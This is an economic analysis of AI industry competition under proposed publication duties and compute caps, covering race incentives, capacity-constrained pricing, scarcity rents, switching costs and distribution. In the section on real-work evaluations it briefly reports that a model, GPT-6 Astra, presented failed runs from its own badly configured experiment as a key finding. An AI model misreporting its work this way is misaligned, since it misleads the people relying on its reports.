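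Fudenberg and Koh conclude that shorter delays make restraint easier to sustain when the danger is moderate. If the danger is low enough, the firms race even with no delay, and if it is high enough, they can hold back however long the delay is. These results apply to profit-seeking firms that lose only their own profits in a disaster. Firms that also cared about harm to others would find restraint easier. The benefit of shorter delays is an argument for letting outsiders see unreleased models, which companies could allow without publishing their methods.

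Disclosure can still alarm a rival that had no plans to speed up. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) reports that OpenAI began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. In Ding's model, a laboratory finds proof that its AI has a dangerous capability and decides whether to warn the public. The warning contains no technical secrets, but advanced projects are more likely to find such proof, so a rival may conclude that it is falling behind and speed up.

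Advanced laboratories have the most to lose when rivals react to a warning, so they keep quiet more often. Rivals know this and don't always react to a voluntary warning. If every laboratory had to report, a warning would be better evidence that its sender was ahead, and rivals might react every time. Public safety reports carry this risk, as does published research. The risk applies only while the rival still has a realistic chance of catching up. Warnings also help people defend against the danger. Ding finds that voluntary warnings reduce the risk of accidents overall when a laboratory's only reward for warning is that lower risk.

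### Free-riding on the best coding model

A similar argument supports internal model transparency, which would make a developer serve its internal models to researchers at rival companies. If every company could use the best coding model for its research, none would gain a research advantage by building it. Each company could let another pay for that model and spend its own money on something it would not have to share, such as better scientific data. Companies would then invest less in automating AI research, even though no regulator had told them to slow down.

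Suppose the best coding model costs $60 million to build and saves its owner $40 million in research costs. Keeping it from rivals is worth another $50 million, because the owner can overtake them in other fields. The total benefit is $90 million, so the company builds it. If rivals get access, the $50 million disappears, and the research savings alone don't justify building the model.

But companies also sell coding models to customers. If a model would bring in another $100 million in sales, the company will build it whatever its rivals may do with it. The proposal's author concedes this point, which is probably the most important weakness in the argument because coding tools already earn a lot of money. Rivals would also have to pay for access, which gives the owner back some of the benefit, whereas anyone can read published research for free.

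The rule could still speed up AI at first, because it would help lagging companies immediately, while the leaders would need time to cut their investment in coding models. How much they eventually cut would depend on how much of that investment is meant to keep them ahead in research, which nobody outside the companies knows. The rule seems more likely to keep rivals at a similar level than to slow them all down.

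### Reasons to keep racing

Google published the transformer's design in 2017, but that didn't prevent a race. OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on the design. A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan argues that most advances in AI so far came from researchers who shared their knowledge freely, so keeping discoveries secret can't be what drives progress.

Publishing the transformer gave many companies a common starting point, and they could then compete with improvements that they kept secret. Publishing another single discovery could have the same effect, but a rule that also covered all later improvements would leave companies less to compete with. Google also published the transformer by choice. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models a developer that wants to be as far as possible ahead of its best rival, or as little as possible behind. The developer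 gains by opening its work if outside contributions help it more than the work helps that rival. Weaker developers are more likely to gain this way, because the leaders have little to learn from their work. The history of voluntary publication is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if leaders had to reveal the discoveries they would most like to keep secret.

Companies that are behind might also respond by speeding up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were losing, and they also responded to their opponent's previous choices. So if publication helped laggards catch up, it might make them more careful. But in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of competition between states, catching up can have the opposite effect. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, the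 laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Similarly, *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that companies are more likely to release AI too early when their technologies are more alike, although they may also wait and learn from a rival's experience.

One stylised experiment and several models with different assumptions are too little evidence to settle how laggards would respond to a rival's discovery. A compute limit would at least restrict their response, because a company already using its full research allowance couldn't add more chips.

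A leader could also demand something in return for its discoveries. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the leader shares technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because either side can stop cooperating if the other breaks its promise. A general duty to publish gives the laggard the discoveries whether or not it shows restraint, so the leader has less to bargain with.

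Even if no company could keep a method to itself, the company with the best product might still win most of the customers. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. In the model, firms race once the market exceeds a critical size, even though they expect to be worse off if they succeed. Publishing methods reduces this pressure only as far as it reduces the prize for being first, and a good deal of that prize would remain because data, customers and product quality would not be shared.

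The incentive might also weaken for research that people want. A cheaper way to run models or a method that helps find new medicines could fail the same test as the $60 million discovery. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin find that firms acting separately do less research than would be best for society, whether spillovers are small or large. Gan finds that racing laboratories do far more than is good even for themselves. They reach opposite conclusions because only Gan's model includes a catastrophe, so the case for weakening the incentive depends heavily on how dangerous the research is. A government could still pay for particular discoveries. In the earlier example, $30 million would cover the company's loss and leave it willing to publish.

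### Rivalry and the speed of the field

When companies share discoveries, they can compete less hard in research while AI as a whole advances faster. Suppose company A makes four useful discoveries a year and company B makes two, with no overlap. Under secrecy, A's models improve by four steps a year and B's by two. If both publish everything immediately and do half as much research, they make three discoveries between them and both improve by three steps. The frontier moves more slowly, although B improves faster. If they cut their research by only a quarter, both improve by 4.5 steps and the frontier moves faster than under secrecy.

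In this example, publication slows progress at the frontier only if research falls by more than a third. If B's discoveries only repeated A's, any fall in A's research would slow progress. In both cases, neither company can use a new method to get ahead, so a regulator who sees that the rivalry has ended learns very little about how fast the field is advancing.

A compute limit makes publication less likely to slow research. Suppose A would like to use 2 million chips for research, but the limit allows only 200,000. If publication halves the number A wants, A still uses all 200,000. A and B then do as much research as they would if they kept their results secret, and each can also use the other's results. Under a compute limit, publication would therefore speed up the field unless it weakened the incentive to race so much that A no longer wanted its full allowance.

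Company A would have less reason to break the limit, however, because it would gain less from extra research. A government that wanted both less rivalry and a slower frontier would probably have to set the research allowance lower than it would if research were secret, to offset the progress companies make by reading each other's work.

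## Prices and profits when models are alike and compute is scarce

Daniel Kokotajlo expects shared research to turn AI into a commodity, a product that buyers can get from many sellers and choose mainly by price. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarised, he says that by the mid-2030s under Plan A, companies in several countries have reached the common capability ceiling. AI has by then "sort of commoditised", and many equivalent products compete for market share.

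Two parts of the plan produce this result. Companies publish their training recipes, which helps others catch up and works against monopoly, as Kokotajlo told the Lawfare podcast in August 2026. The ceiling then stops the leaders from moving further ahead while the others catch up. Without the ceiling, the leader would probably stay a few months ahead even if companies published their recipes.

In *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project writes that the slowdown and the duty to publish it proposes would dramatically cut AI companies' profits in the short run, compared with a race. It still expects those companies to be the biggest winners in an economy transformed by AI.

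Similar products reduce profits only if sellers can serve everyone who wants to buy. Under a compute limit, AI companies may not have enough chips to do that, so they could still charge high prices for identical models.

### Identical models and limited capacity

Suppose two firms sell identical models. Demand is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the total number of units customers buy at that price. Each unit costs 10 to run. If each firm has enough chips to serve every customer and one charges 50, the other can charge 49 and take all the customers. The first then charges 48, and the cuts continue until the price reaches 10, below which the firms would lose money. Customers buy 90 units and the firms make no profit. Economists call this Bertrand competition, after the economist who described it in 1883.

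Now suppose each firm has only enough chips for 25 units. At a price of 50, customers want exactly the 50 units that the firms can supply. A firm that cut its price to 49 would sell no more, because it already sells everything it can make. Raising the price to 55 would reduce its sales to 20 units and its profit from 1,000 to 900. The price therefore stays at 50, and the joint profit is 2,000.

Kreps and Scheinkman (1983) analysed the general case in *Quantity Precommitment and Bertrand Competition Yield Cournot Outcomes*. In their model, two firms first build capacity and then compete on price. The outcome is the same as the one Cournot found in 1838 for firms that choose quantities and let the market set the price. They also worked out when the price settles at the level that just sells all the capacity. In the example, this happens as long as neither firm has more than 30 units of capacity.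 Beyond that there is no stable price, because each firm wants to undercut a rival whose price is high, but earns more by charging the remaining customers a higher price when the rival's price is low and it sells out. Price competition becomes fully effective only when each firm could serve the whole market by itself.

| Capacity of each firm | Price | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 70 | 1,800 |
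| 22.5 | 55 | 2,025 |
| 25 | 50 | 2,000 |
| 30 | 40 | 1,800 |
| 40 | moves between about 26 and 35 | 1,250 on average |
| 90 or more | 10 | 0 |

A monopolist with unlimited chips would sell 45 units at 55 and earn 2,025. Two competing firms, each capped at 25 units, together earn 99% of that without communicating. A government that caps serving capacity can therefore raise the industry's profit almost to that of a cartel, though companies that agreed on such a limit themselves would be breaking competition law.

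More sellers wouldn't lower the price while the cap lasts. Ten firms with capacity for five units each also supply 50 units, so the price is still 50. If the ten could build as much capacity as they liked, and chips cost almost nothing, the price would be about 18. Prices could therefore be high even with Kokotajlo's many equivalent suppliers, depending on how much compute they had in total.

These figures treat the chips as already paid for. If each unit of capacity cost another 15 to build, the two firms would choose to build only 25 units each, and a cap at that level would change nothing. A cap raises prices only if it is lower than what the firms would have built. Chips are most of the expense. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. If the owner spreads the construction cost over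 five years, operating costs are only about a tenth of the annual total. A price equal to the operating cost would never recover the cost of construction, so investors would stop building until capacity was scarce enough to raise the price.

Kreps and Scheinkman say they didn't mean to portray any important real industry. They assume that customers go first to the cheapest seller, and warn that this assumption matters. They also assume that both firms have the same costs. Deneckere and Kovenock later showed that their result need not hold when running costs differ, as they do between AI developers. Google, for example, uses chips of its own design.

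A firm with lower costs than its rival can make a profit even without a capacity limit. If one firm can run the model for 10 and the other needs 20, the first can charge just under 20, serve everyone and earn about 800. A duty to publish would narrow the part of the cost gap that comes from better methods, but not the part that comes from better chips.

### Rules that add serving capacity

An inference floor lowers prices if it moves chips from research to serving customers. When it raises each firm's serving capacity from 25 to 30, the price falls from 50 to 40, customers get 20% more service, and joint profit falls to 1,800. A cap on research compute has much the same effect, because serving customers is the most obvious use for chips that a company can no longer use for research. A cap on the number of chips a company may own has the opposite effect and raises prices.

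A floor could stop working if companies are allowed to leave chips idle. A firm with capacity for 40 units, whose rival sells 30, earns the most by selling 30 and leaving a quarter of its chips idle. If the government wanted lower prices as well as less research, it would have to measure how much customers receive.

Demand also changes. If more businesses adopt AI and demand becomes P = 140 − Q while the cap stays at 50 units, the price rises from 50 to 90 and the joint profit doubles to 4,000. A cap that had little effect in its first year could become very profitable for the companies a few years later. Plan A avoids some of this because the world's stock of chips keeps growing, and Kokotajlo expects goods and services to become very cheap.

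Better methods add capacity as well as cutting costs. If a new method lets every chip serve 20% more customers, a firm that used to serve 25 units can serve 30, and its running cost per unit falls from 10 to about 8.3. If only one firm has the method, its profit rises from 1,000 to 1,100. If both have it, the price falls to 40 and each earns 950, less than before the discovery. Customers gain the most. Scarce compute gives companies a strong reason to use chips efficiently, but a duty to publish their methods could leave all of them with lower profits. This happens when capacity is so tight that the firms' combined output is close to a monopolist's. With looser limits, they might keep part of the saving.

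### What customers pay in 2026

Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price of equivalent performance falls by a median factor of 50 per year. It also compares a small Alibaba model, Qwen 3.5-35B, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two match on some tests, but a million input tokens cost $0.10 with Qwen and $3 with Claude.

Newer models keep prices high at the top of the market. In spring 2026, Anthropic charged $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.7, according to the discussion under *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*. DeepSeek charged $0.87 for V4-Pro during a promotion and $3.48 afterwards, about a seventh of the Claude price. Some of the difference may reflect the cost of serving the model rather than a premium. One participant estimated that a developer might need to charge $10 to $25 to break even on requests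 that fill a million-token context (the text a model can process at once), though shorter requests cost less to serve.

Several companies can host the same open-weight model from DeepSeek or Alibaba. These hosts sell an identical product, so Bertrand's argument should apply to them first.

The cost of mistakes helps explain why people still buy expensive models. Suppose Claude costs $1 per task and an open-weight model costs $0.10 but fails on 20 more tasks in every hundred. The open-weight model saves $0.90 per task, but once a failure costs the customer more than $4.50, Claude is cheaper overall. A few minutes of a programmer's time cost more than that. For sorting emails, where a mistake costs little, the open-weight model is the better choice.

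Anthropic's sales suggest that many buyers still want the better model. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) gives revenue of $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and a reported $16.8 billion in the third. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), an article on the prospectus for the company's share sale, reports that the number of businesses paying Anthropic more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900. The best open-weight models were only a few months behind during this growth, so a short lag evidently doesn't make a product a commodity. Loyalty to Anthropic's coding tools may account for some of the sales. Growth slowed in the third quarter, and Williams raises the possibility that demand is nearing saturation.

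To add the premium to the example, suppose customers value each unit of A's model at 20 more than a unit of B's. With unlimited chips, B's price falls to 10, and A can charge just under 30, take the whole market and earn about 1,800. If publication halves the difference in quality, A's profit also halves. With a cap of 25 units each, A charges 70 and B charges 50, so A earns 1,500 and B earns 1,000. If publication then makes the models identical, A loses the 500 it earned from quality, but each firm still earns 1,000 because chips are scarce.

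It is still unclear how many customers would accept a cheaper model. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists the share that "good enough" AI will take as a major uncertainty. That share would probably grow if the leading model improved less each year, because fewer customers would have a task that only the newest model can do.

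An older worry was that one company would take the entire market. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, described fierce competition but thought that economies of scale could concentrate the industry. They also worried about companies that own several stages of production. Two years later, OpenAI, the best-known developer at the time, has not come to dominate the market, and Anthropic has overtaken it by some measures. The concern about ownership has proved more accurate. Anthropic now buys computing from Google and SpaceX, both of which sell competing models. CNAS still finds meaningful concentration among both chip and model companies.

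### What developers earn

The most detailed public estimate of what a leading model earns is for GPT-5. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, covers all of OpenAI's products between August and December 2025, when GPT-5 was its main model. It estimates revenue of $6 billion and inference costs of $4 billion. That leaves a gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, of about 30%, with a 90% confidence interval of 25% to 45%. Software companies usually have gross margins of 60% to 80%.

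The remaining $2 billion roughly covered the staff who ran the products, marketing and administration, but not research. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's launch, and had only four months to earn that back from the model before a successor replaced it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months. Sevilla and colleagues compare leading models to infrastructure that loses its value very quickly.

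Free users accounted for 40% to 50% of OpenAI's inference spending. If that share held for the GPT-5 period, paying customers cost a little over $2 billion to serve and brought in $6 billion. Free service is partly advertising, and a company with spare chips may find it worthwhile. Once chips are scarce, each free answer takes the place of one that somebody would pay for. So a serving cap would probably shrink free service, and raise margins that way, before it raised any published price.

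A company's average margin can also be high when the margin on its best model is low. FutureSearch, a research firm, had predicted that OpenAI's margins would stay above 50% through 2025. It says they did on a blended measure but not on frontier models, because customers moved towards cheaper older models and business contracts. Dubach gives a lower company-wide figure, an adjusted gross margin that fell from 40% to 33% during 2025. These numbers depend on what each analyst counts as a cost of serving customers, but the total loss is less ambiguous. OpenAI had $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs in 2025, according to accounts that the writer Ed Zitron obtained and DSHR's Blog (2026) summarised.

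Anthropic's finances have since improved sharply. Tully reports that in the last quarter of 2025 the company took in less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing infrastructure. In the second quarter of 2026 it took in $11.6 billion against $5.6 billion of compute costs, or a little over $2 for each dollar spent. Its adjusted operating profit for the first half of 2026 was $1.62 billion, about 10% of revenue. That measure excludes the cost of paying employees in shares and some large accounting charges.

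The capacity model predicts a jump like this when demand grows faster than the supply of chips. The jump doesn't prove the model right, because Anthropic may also have made its models cheaper to run or moved buyers to more expensive ones. But it shows that a developer can earn much more per chip within six months, even when rivals sell nearly as good models for less.

### Who keeps the scarcity rent

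In the example with 25 units each, customers pay 50 for something that costs 10 to run. The difference of 40 is a scarcity rent, meaning profit from limited supply, not from either firm having a better product. The developers collect this rent from customers but may have to pass it on to others.

Who gets most of the rent depends largely on where the government puts the limit. If it limits how many chips a developer may use, while factories can make plenty, cloud companies will have more chips than they can lease. They will compete for the few buyers with room under the cap, and the developers will keep most of the rent. If it limits how many chips anyone may make or buy, developers will have to outbid each other for them. A developer would pay up to 40 per unit above running cost rather than go without, so most of the rent could go to whoever owns or makes the chips.

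Chip components can also become the bottleneck. Specialized memory made up 63% of AI chips' component costs in Epoch AI's latest count, up from 52% in early 2024. Newer chips may carry more memory, but the rise is also consistent with memory makers charging more because everyone needs their product. CNAS notes that chip companies have already earned substantial revenue from the AI boom, while fundamental questions remain about how models and applications will make a profit. The AI Futures Project expects Nvidia to stay very profitable under Plan A.

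This division matters little to a company that owns both the chips and the model. Google can take the rent as a chip designer, a cloud company or a developer. It could even earn some of the rent from Anthropic's customers by charging Anthropic more for compute, though long contracts delay such increases. Tully adds that Anthropic has begun to buy some of its own chips and install them in data centres that others operate, which would let it keep more of the rent if chips became scarce.

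Those contracts are a serious risk if the limit is on compute use. Anthropic has agreed to infrastructure deals worth $630 billion and cannot cancel 70% of them by value, so it owes $441 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. If a government forbade Anthropic to use half the chips, it might still have to pay the cloud companies for them unless the law or the contracts released it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time. An inference floor would be easier for Anthropic than a cap on total use, because it could at least try to sell the capacity.

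If a government auctions 50 permits, each allowing one unit of service, and enough companies bid for them, the price of a permit rises towards 40. The government could then collect nearly the whole 2,000, leaving the companies with little more than enough to cover their running costs. If it gives the permits out free, as Bornstein and Bedi prefer, the first holders keep that money. Customers pay 50 per unit in either case. Under Plan A, governments would pay citizens a dividend from the proceeds of a compute permit scheme, which would matter a great deal in a scenario where only 8% of Americans still have jobs.

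In the criticism the group was answering, Seb Krier objected that the plan would create "state-administered scarcity rents". The group first listed this as a misrepresentation, then removed it because it was less clear-cut than the others. It considers tradable permits the most market-based way to impose a limit. Krier has a point that any binding cap creates a rent, however the government distributes it, and that companies will spend money to get a larger share. An auction at least shows how large the rent is.

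### Paying for research

When each customer brings in more than the cost of serving them, a developer can hope to cover its research by adding customers. Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* uses this argument to defend AI companies that lose money overall. Under a tight serving cap, a developer isn't allowed to add chips to serve more customers, so it has to pay for research by charging more per answer, dropping free users, or serving more people with the chips it has.

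Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) predicts upward pressure on prices even without a compute cap, because public investors will demand wider margins. Anthropic now has public investors. Scarce compute would make it easier to satisfy them, since customers who objected to a price rise would find that other suppliers had no spare capacity either.

A slower frontier would also give developers longer to recover each model's costs. GPT-5 brought in about $500 million of gross profit a month, so OpenAI would have needed ten months, not four, to recover $5 billion. If publication let rivals match GPT-5 after a month or two, competition without a cap on serving capacity would cut that monthly profit long before the ten months were over. With a cap, OpenAI could still sell all it could supply, even if customers could get an equally good model elsewhere. Developers might therefore be better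 able to fund research under both rules than under publication alone.

Limiting research compute also lowers a developer's costs, but by less than it seems. OpenAI spent about $15 billion on research and development in 2025 and had roughly $4 billion left after inference costs. Cutting research spending by more than 70% would have closed that gap. But much of that spending pays for chips, and a company with a long contract still owes the money after it moves the chips from research to serving customers. It saves money only if the new customers pay enough or the contract ends.

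If the rules added a lot of serving capacity and made models alike, margins could become too thin to pay for much research. Google and Meta could continue funding it from advertising. Anthropic could draw for some time on the $122 billion in cash and short-term investments it had before its share sale, but investors would want to know what return they were getting. Companies whose only business is selling models would cut back first, so rules intended to spread AI among more developers could leave future research to those with another business.

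High profits wouldn't guarantee research either. Two firms that sell out every day at a price of 50 have plenty of money for research, but a better model earns extra only until the other firm copies it, so they might prefer to pay the money to shareholders. The AI Futures Project accepts, and even wants, less research into new algorithms, because algorithms are hard to contain once discovered. A government could use money from permit auctions to fund the research it did want, which would let it choose the projects without guaranteeing anyone a high price.

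## Products and distribution as sources of advantage

People usually buy a model as part of an app, a coding tool or software they already use. A rival can copy a published training method much sooner than it can win a few million customers. If compute limits and transparency rules made models more alike, products and distribution would account for more of the difference between companies.

### Better products and different products

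In economics, product differentiation is anything that makes customers prefer one seller's product to another's. It is vertical if all customers rank the products the same way, as they would if two models were identical except that one made fewer mistakes. It is horizontal if customers rank them differently, perhaps because one model is better at coding and the other at mathematics.

With vertical differentiation and plenty of chips, the better firm can take the whole market. When every customer valued A's model at 20 more than B's and each model cost 10 per customer to run, A could charge just under 30 and win every customer. Now suppose customers' preferences are spread evenly, from people who would pay 20 more for A's model to people who would pay 20 more for B's. In the standard model of this case, introduced by the economist Harold Hotelling in 1929, both firms charge 30. A firm that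 cut its price would attract some undecided customers, but it would lose more by charging its existing customers less. Each firm serves half the market and earns 20 per customer, though neither has the better model overall.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models differ partly in this horizontal way. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. Astra set a record on the mathematics tests, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering. The research firm SemiAnalysis later tested newer models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was bad at software engineering, while Fable 5.2 was smart but expensive.

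For easy tasks, the best model may have no advantage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, judges that Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most household uses, so people may as well choose between them by style. Anthropic also sells speed, charging double for answers 2.5 times as fast. Faster service usually takes more chip capacity per customer, so such a product would become expensive under a tight serving limit.

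A duty to publish would probably reduce vertical differences more than horizontal ones. B could learn A's general methods, but both firms would still have to decide which skills to train. A cap on research compute makes that decision harder to avoid. If a firm can't lead in everything with 100,000 research chips, it has good reason to specialise where its rival is weak, and if both firms do this, they can keep pricing above cost.

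### Equal scores and unequal work

Epoch AI tests how useful models are by giving them tasks that its own staff do. In October 2026 there were 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders use a checklist of what Epoch AI would expect from an employee, and a score of 100% means that it could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 65%.

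A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the next versions. They were roughly equal on Epoch AI's index, but GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65% in the test, while Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. None of the six models in the test met the employee standard on any task, so a person would still have had to check and repair the work.

If repair time were proportional to the missing points, Fable would leave about half as much work as Astra, with 18 points missing against 35. Hong and colleagues warn that models may be earning their points on the easier items, so the true difference could be larger or smaller. A single mistake can also produce a misleading result. In an October example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with an output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

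This evidence comes from one organisation's work, graded by its own staff, and SemiAnalysis ranked the same two models in the opposite order that month. The gap also appeared within a single round of releases and could disappear in the next. Still, a company that tries both models on its own work may find a good reason to pay more for one, even if their headline scores are the same. A government that used an index to judge whether publication had made models interchangeable could easily conclude too soon that it had.

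### The cost of leaving

A switching cost is what a customer loses in money, time or convenience by changing supplier. An assistant that has stored a year of someone's preferences is more useful to them than an equally capable one that has stored none. Connected accounts add to the switching cost of personal agents. Parvez (2026), in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, describes agents that can use a person's emails, logins and calendar, and in some cases phone notifications. Anyone who changes agent has to grant all this access again and decide whether to trust another company with it.

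Businesses have more to move when they switch models. A bank that uses Claude to write software may have connected it to the systems that test and release its code, written internal rules for its use, and had its security staff approve it. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that these connections protect Anthropic better than its test scores do, because a benchmark lead has a half-life of six to twelve months, while switching costs don't fade in this way. PitchBook sells research to investors, and its argument would support a high price for Anthropic's shares, but it is right that a company can't replace these connections just by choosing another model.

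A switching cost lets a supplier charge more for an equal product. Suppose companies A and B sell assistants that run on identical models and cost $100 a year per customer to provide, and the market lasts two years. Switching assistants takes a customer time worth $60. In the second year, B won't charge less than $100 because it has no later sales to gain, so A can charge its existing customers just under $160 and keep them.

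Both firms know in the first year that each new customer will bring in an extra $60 later, so a firm can charge $40 at first and still break even. Competition between equal firms pushes the first-year price down to about $40. The table shows this case and three others.

| Case | First-year price | Second-year price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving is free | $100 | $100 | $200 |
| Moving costs $60 | $40 | $160 | $200 |
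| Moving costs $20 | $80 | $120 | $200 |
| Moving costs $60 and scarce chips raise the market price to $150 | $90 | $210 | $300 |

In the first three cases customers pay the same in total, but a switching cost makes them pay later. That result depends on firms competing equally for new customers. A firm that already has the customers, or can reach them more cheaply than its rival, doesn't have to give away the whole $60. If the market lasts longer, a rival can afford to pay part of the customer's switching cost, which limits how much the current supplier can charge.

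Anthropic's free service is a real version of the first-year discount. 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), an article on the company's prospectus, explains that Anthropic counts the computing for free users as a sales and marketing expense. That category, which also includes advertising, staff and fees to partners, came to $3.8 billion in the first half of 2026. The company says free access is largely meant to build awareness and habits. If a serving cap shrank free service, developers would lose one way of winning customers early.

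Anthropic also offers discounts to businesses that commit to a minimum spend for several years. Kahn reports that in June the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. That is about four months of sales at the average rate for the first half of the year, so most of its future income depends on customers choosing to stay.

### Defaults, bundles and feedback

A default is the product people get if they don't choose another. The assistant button on a new phone, for example, usually opens the assistant the manufacturer set up. Changing it may take only a minute, but many people won't bother if the default is good enough, so defaults matter most when models are nearly equal.

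Publication could strengthen the advantage of being the default. Suppose customers value A's model at 30 more than B's, but B's is the default and replacing it takes effort worth 20. At equal prices, they switch to A. If publication halves the difference in quality to 15, they stay with B even though its model is still worse, and B could charge up to 5 more than A without losing them.

Bundling means selling several products for one price. If an employer already pays $30 a month per person for office software that includes an AI assistant, a separate assistant at $20 has to be worth $20 more than the included one. The separate assistant would therefore lose to a somewhat worse one in the bundle, even if both cost the same to provide. OpenAI seems to want its own bundle. *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched more than 20 products at its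 September event, including a potential competitor to Google Workspace, Google's email and office software.

A company also learns from how people use its products. When programmers accept, correct or reject a model's code, its developer learns where the model fails and can build training tasks around those failures. A better model then attracts more users, who supply more corrections. How much this helps would depend on the rules, since the AI Futures Project's minimum for customer compute comes with a ban on training on customer data. Even with such a ban, a company with many users would know better than its rivals which features to build next.

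### The customers each company has

CNAS distinguishes four markets for AI: businesses, consumers, governments, and a developer's own internal uses, such as targeting advertisements. Companies with similar models can hold very different positions in these markets.

OpenAI's main route to consumers is ChatGPT. Since September 2026 it has included Dots, agents that browse the web, send emails and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Dots first required a $100 monthly subscription, but on 2 December OpenAI extended them to the $20 plan and to much of Europe, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). A month earlier, an OpenAI executive had called such features "compute-heavy" and said that wide release would need a breakthrough in efficiency. OpenAI now sends many tasks to cheaper models. By its own measure, one of them costs about a seventh as much as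 GPT-6 Astra on the more challenging everyday tasks.

OpenAI already has to economise on compute to reach more consumers, and a serving limit would make that more urgent. If OpenAI had to publish its methods for saving compute, Meta could make the same savings. OpenAI also has limited money for discounts. Forlini cites reports that it expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year and is struggling to raise $20 billion.

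Meta released its own agent, Muse, on 8 September, and the app quickly reached the top of Apple's chart of free apps. OpenAI followed with a rival agent three weeks later. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Muse Rival Arrives Half-Baked* (2026) reported that voice commands failed during OpenAI's live demonstration. Meta can advertise Muse in its social apps at little cost. Even if Muse earns nothing, Meta can still profit from AI that improves its advertising.

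Google has perhaps the widest reach, through Search, Chrome, YouTube, Android, Gmail and Docs, but this didn't help it much with programmers in the spring of 2026. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) cites an informal survey in which fewer than 1% of respondents preferred Google's Gemini for coding, and reports that even engineers at Google DeepMind preferred Claude. Respondents may have been unusually fond of Anthropic, but such low support for Gemini suggests that Google's reach couldn't make up for a weaker coding product. Mantell and Stewart note that by October, Gemini 4 Argon had tied Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index, just behind the leaders. Google's other products become more valuable as a way to sell its models as those models get closer to the best.

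Anthropic mainly serves businesses. About 80% of its $16.28 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026 came from fees that rise with use, and its five largest customers supplied only about a quarter of revenue, according to 华尔街见闻. Much of the revenue comes from coding. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that users of Claude's enterprise plan who don't use its coding tool cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. The heaviest 5% of coding users spend about 20 times as much, or up to roughly $1,500. PitchBook puts Anthropic's share of enterprise coding at 54%.

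Because Anthropic charges by use, it can earn less per task when its models become more efficient. Opus 5.5 costs customers 40% less per task than Opus 5, so they would have to run two-thirds more tasks for revenue to stay the same. So far they have run far more than that. Businesses that were already customers a year earlier now spend about nine times as much on average, but many of them could have left. The average would be the same if half had left and the rest spent 18 times as much.

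Anthropic also depends on other companies to reach its customers. The share of its revenue coming through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds rose from about 11% in 2023 to 48% in the first half of 2026. A business that already buys computing from Amazon can add Claude to the same bill, using its existing contracts and security checks. But cloud companies can also offer other models alongside Claude, including their own. If publication made those models as good as Claude, the cloud companies could ask Anthropic for a larger fee.

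Amazon and Microsoft can earn money whichever developer wins. Microsoft received about 81% of what OpenAI spent on serving customers in 2025, and nearly half of OpenAI's total costs, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Microsoft also sells office software to many of the businesses that AI developers sell to, so it can compete for customers with a developer that rents its computing.

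### Whether the rules favour firms with distribution

Transparency would help companies that have many customers and a weaker model. Google could read how Anthropic trained its coding model, but Anthropic would still lack Google's ability to put a model on every Android phone. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025), an issue brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warned that large technology companies could use their control of distribution to "pick winners and losers". That control would matter more if rivals could no longer get around it by building better models.

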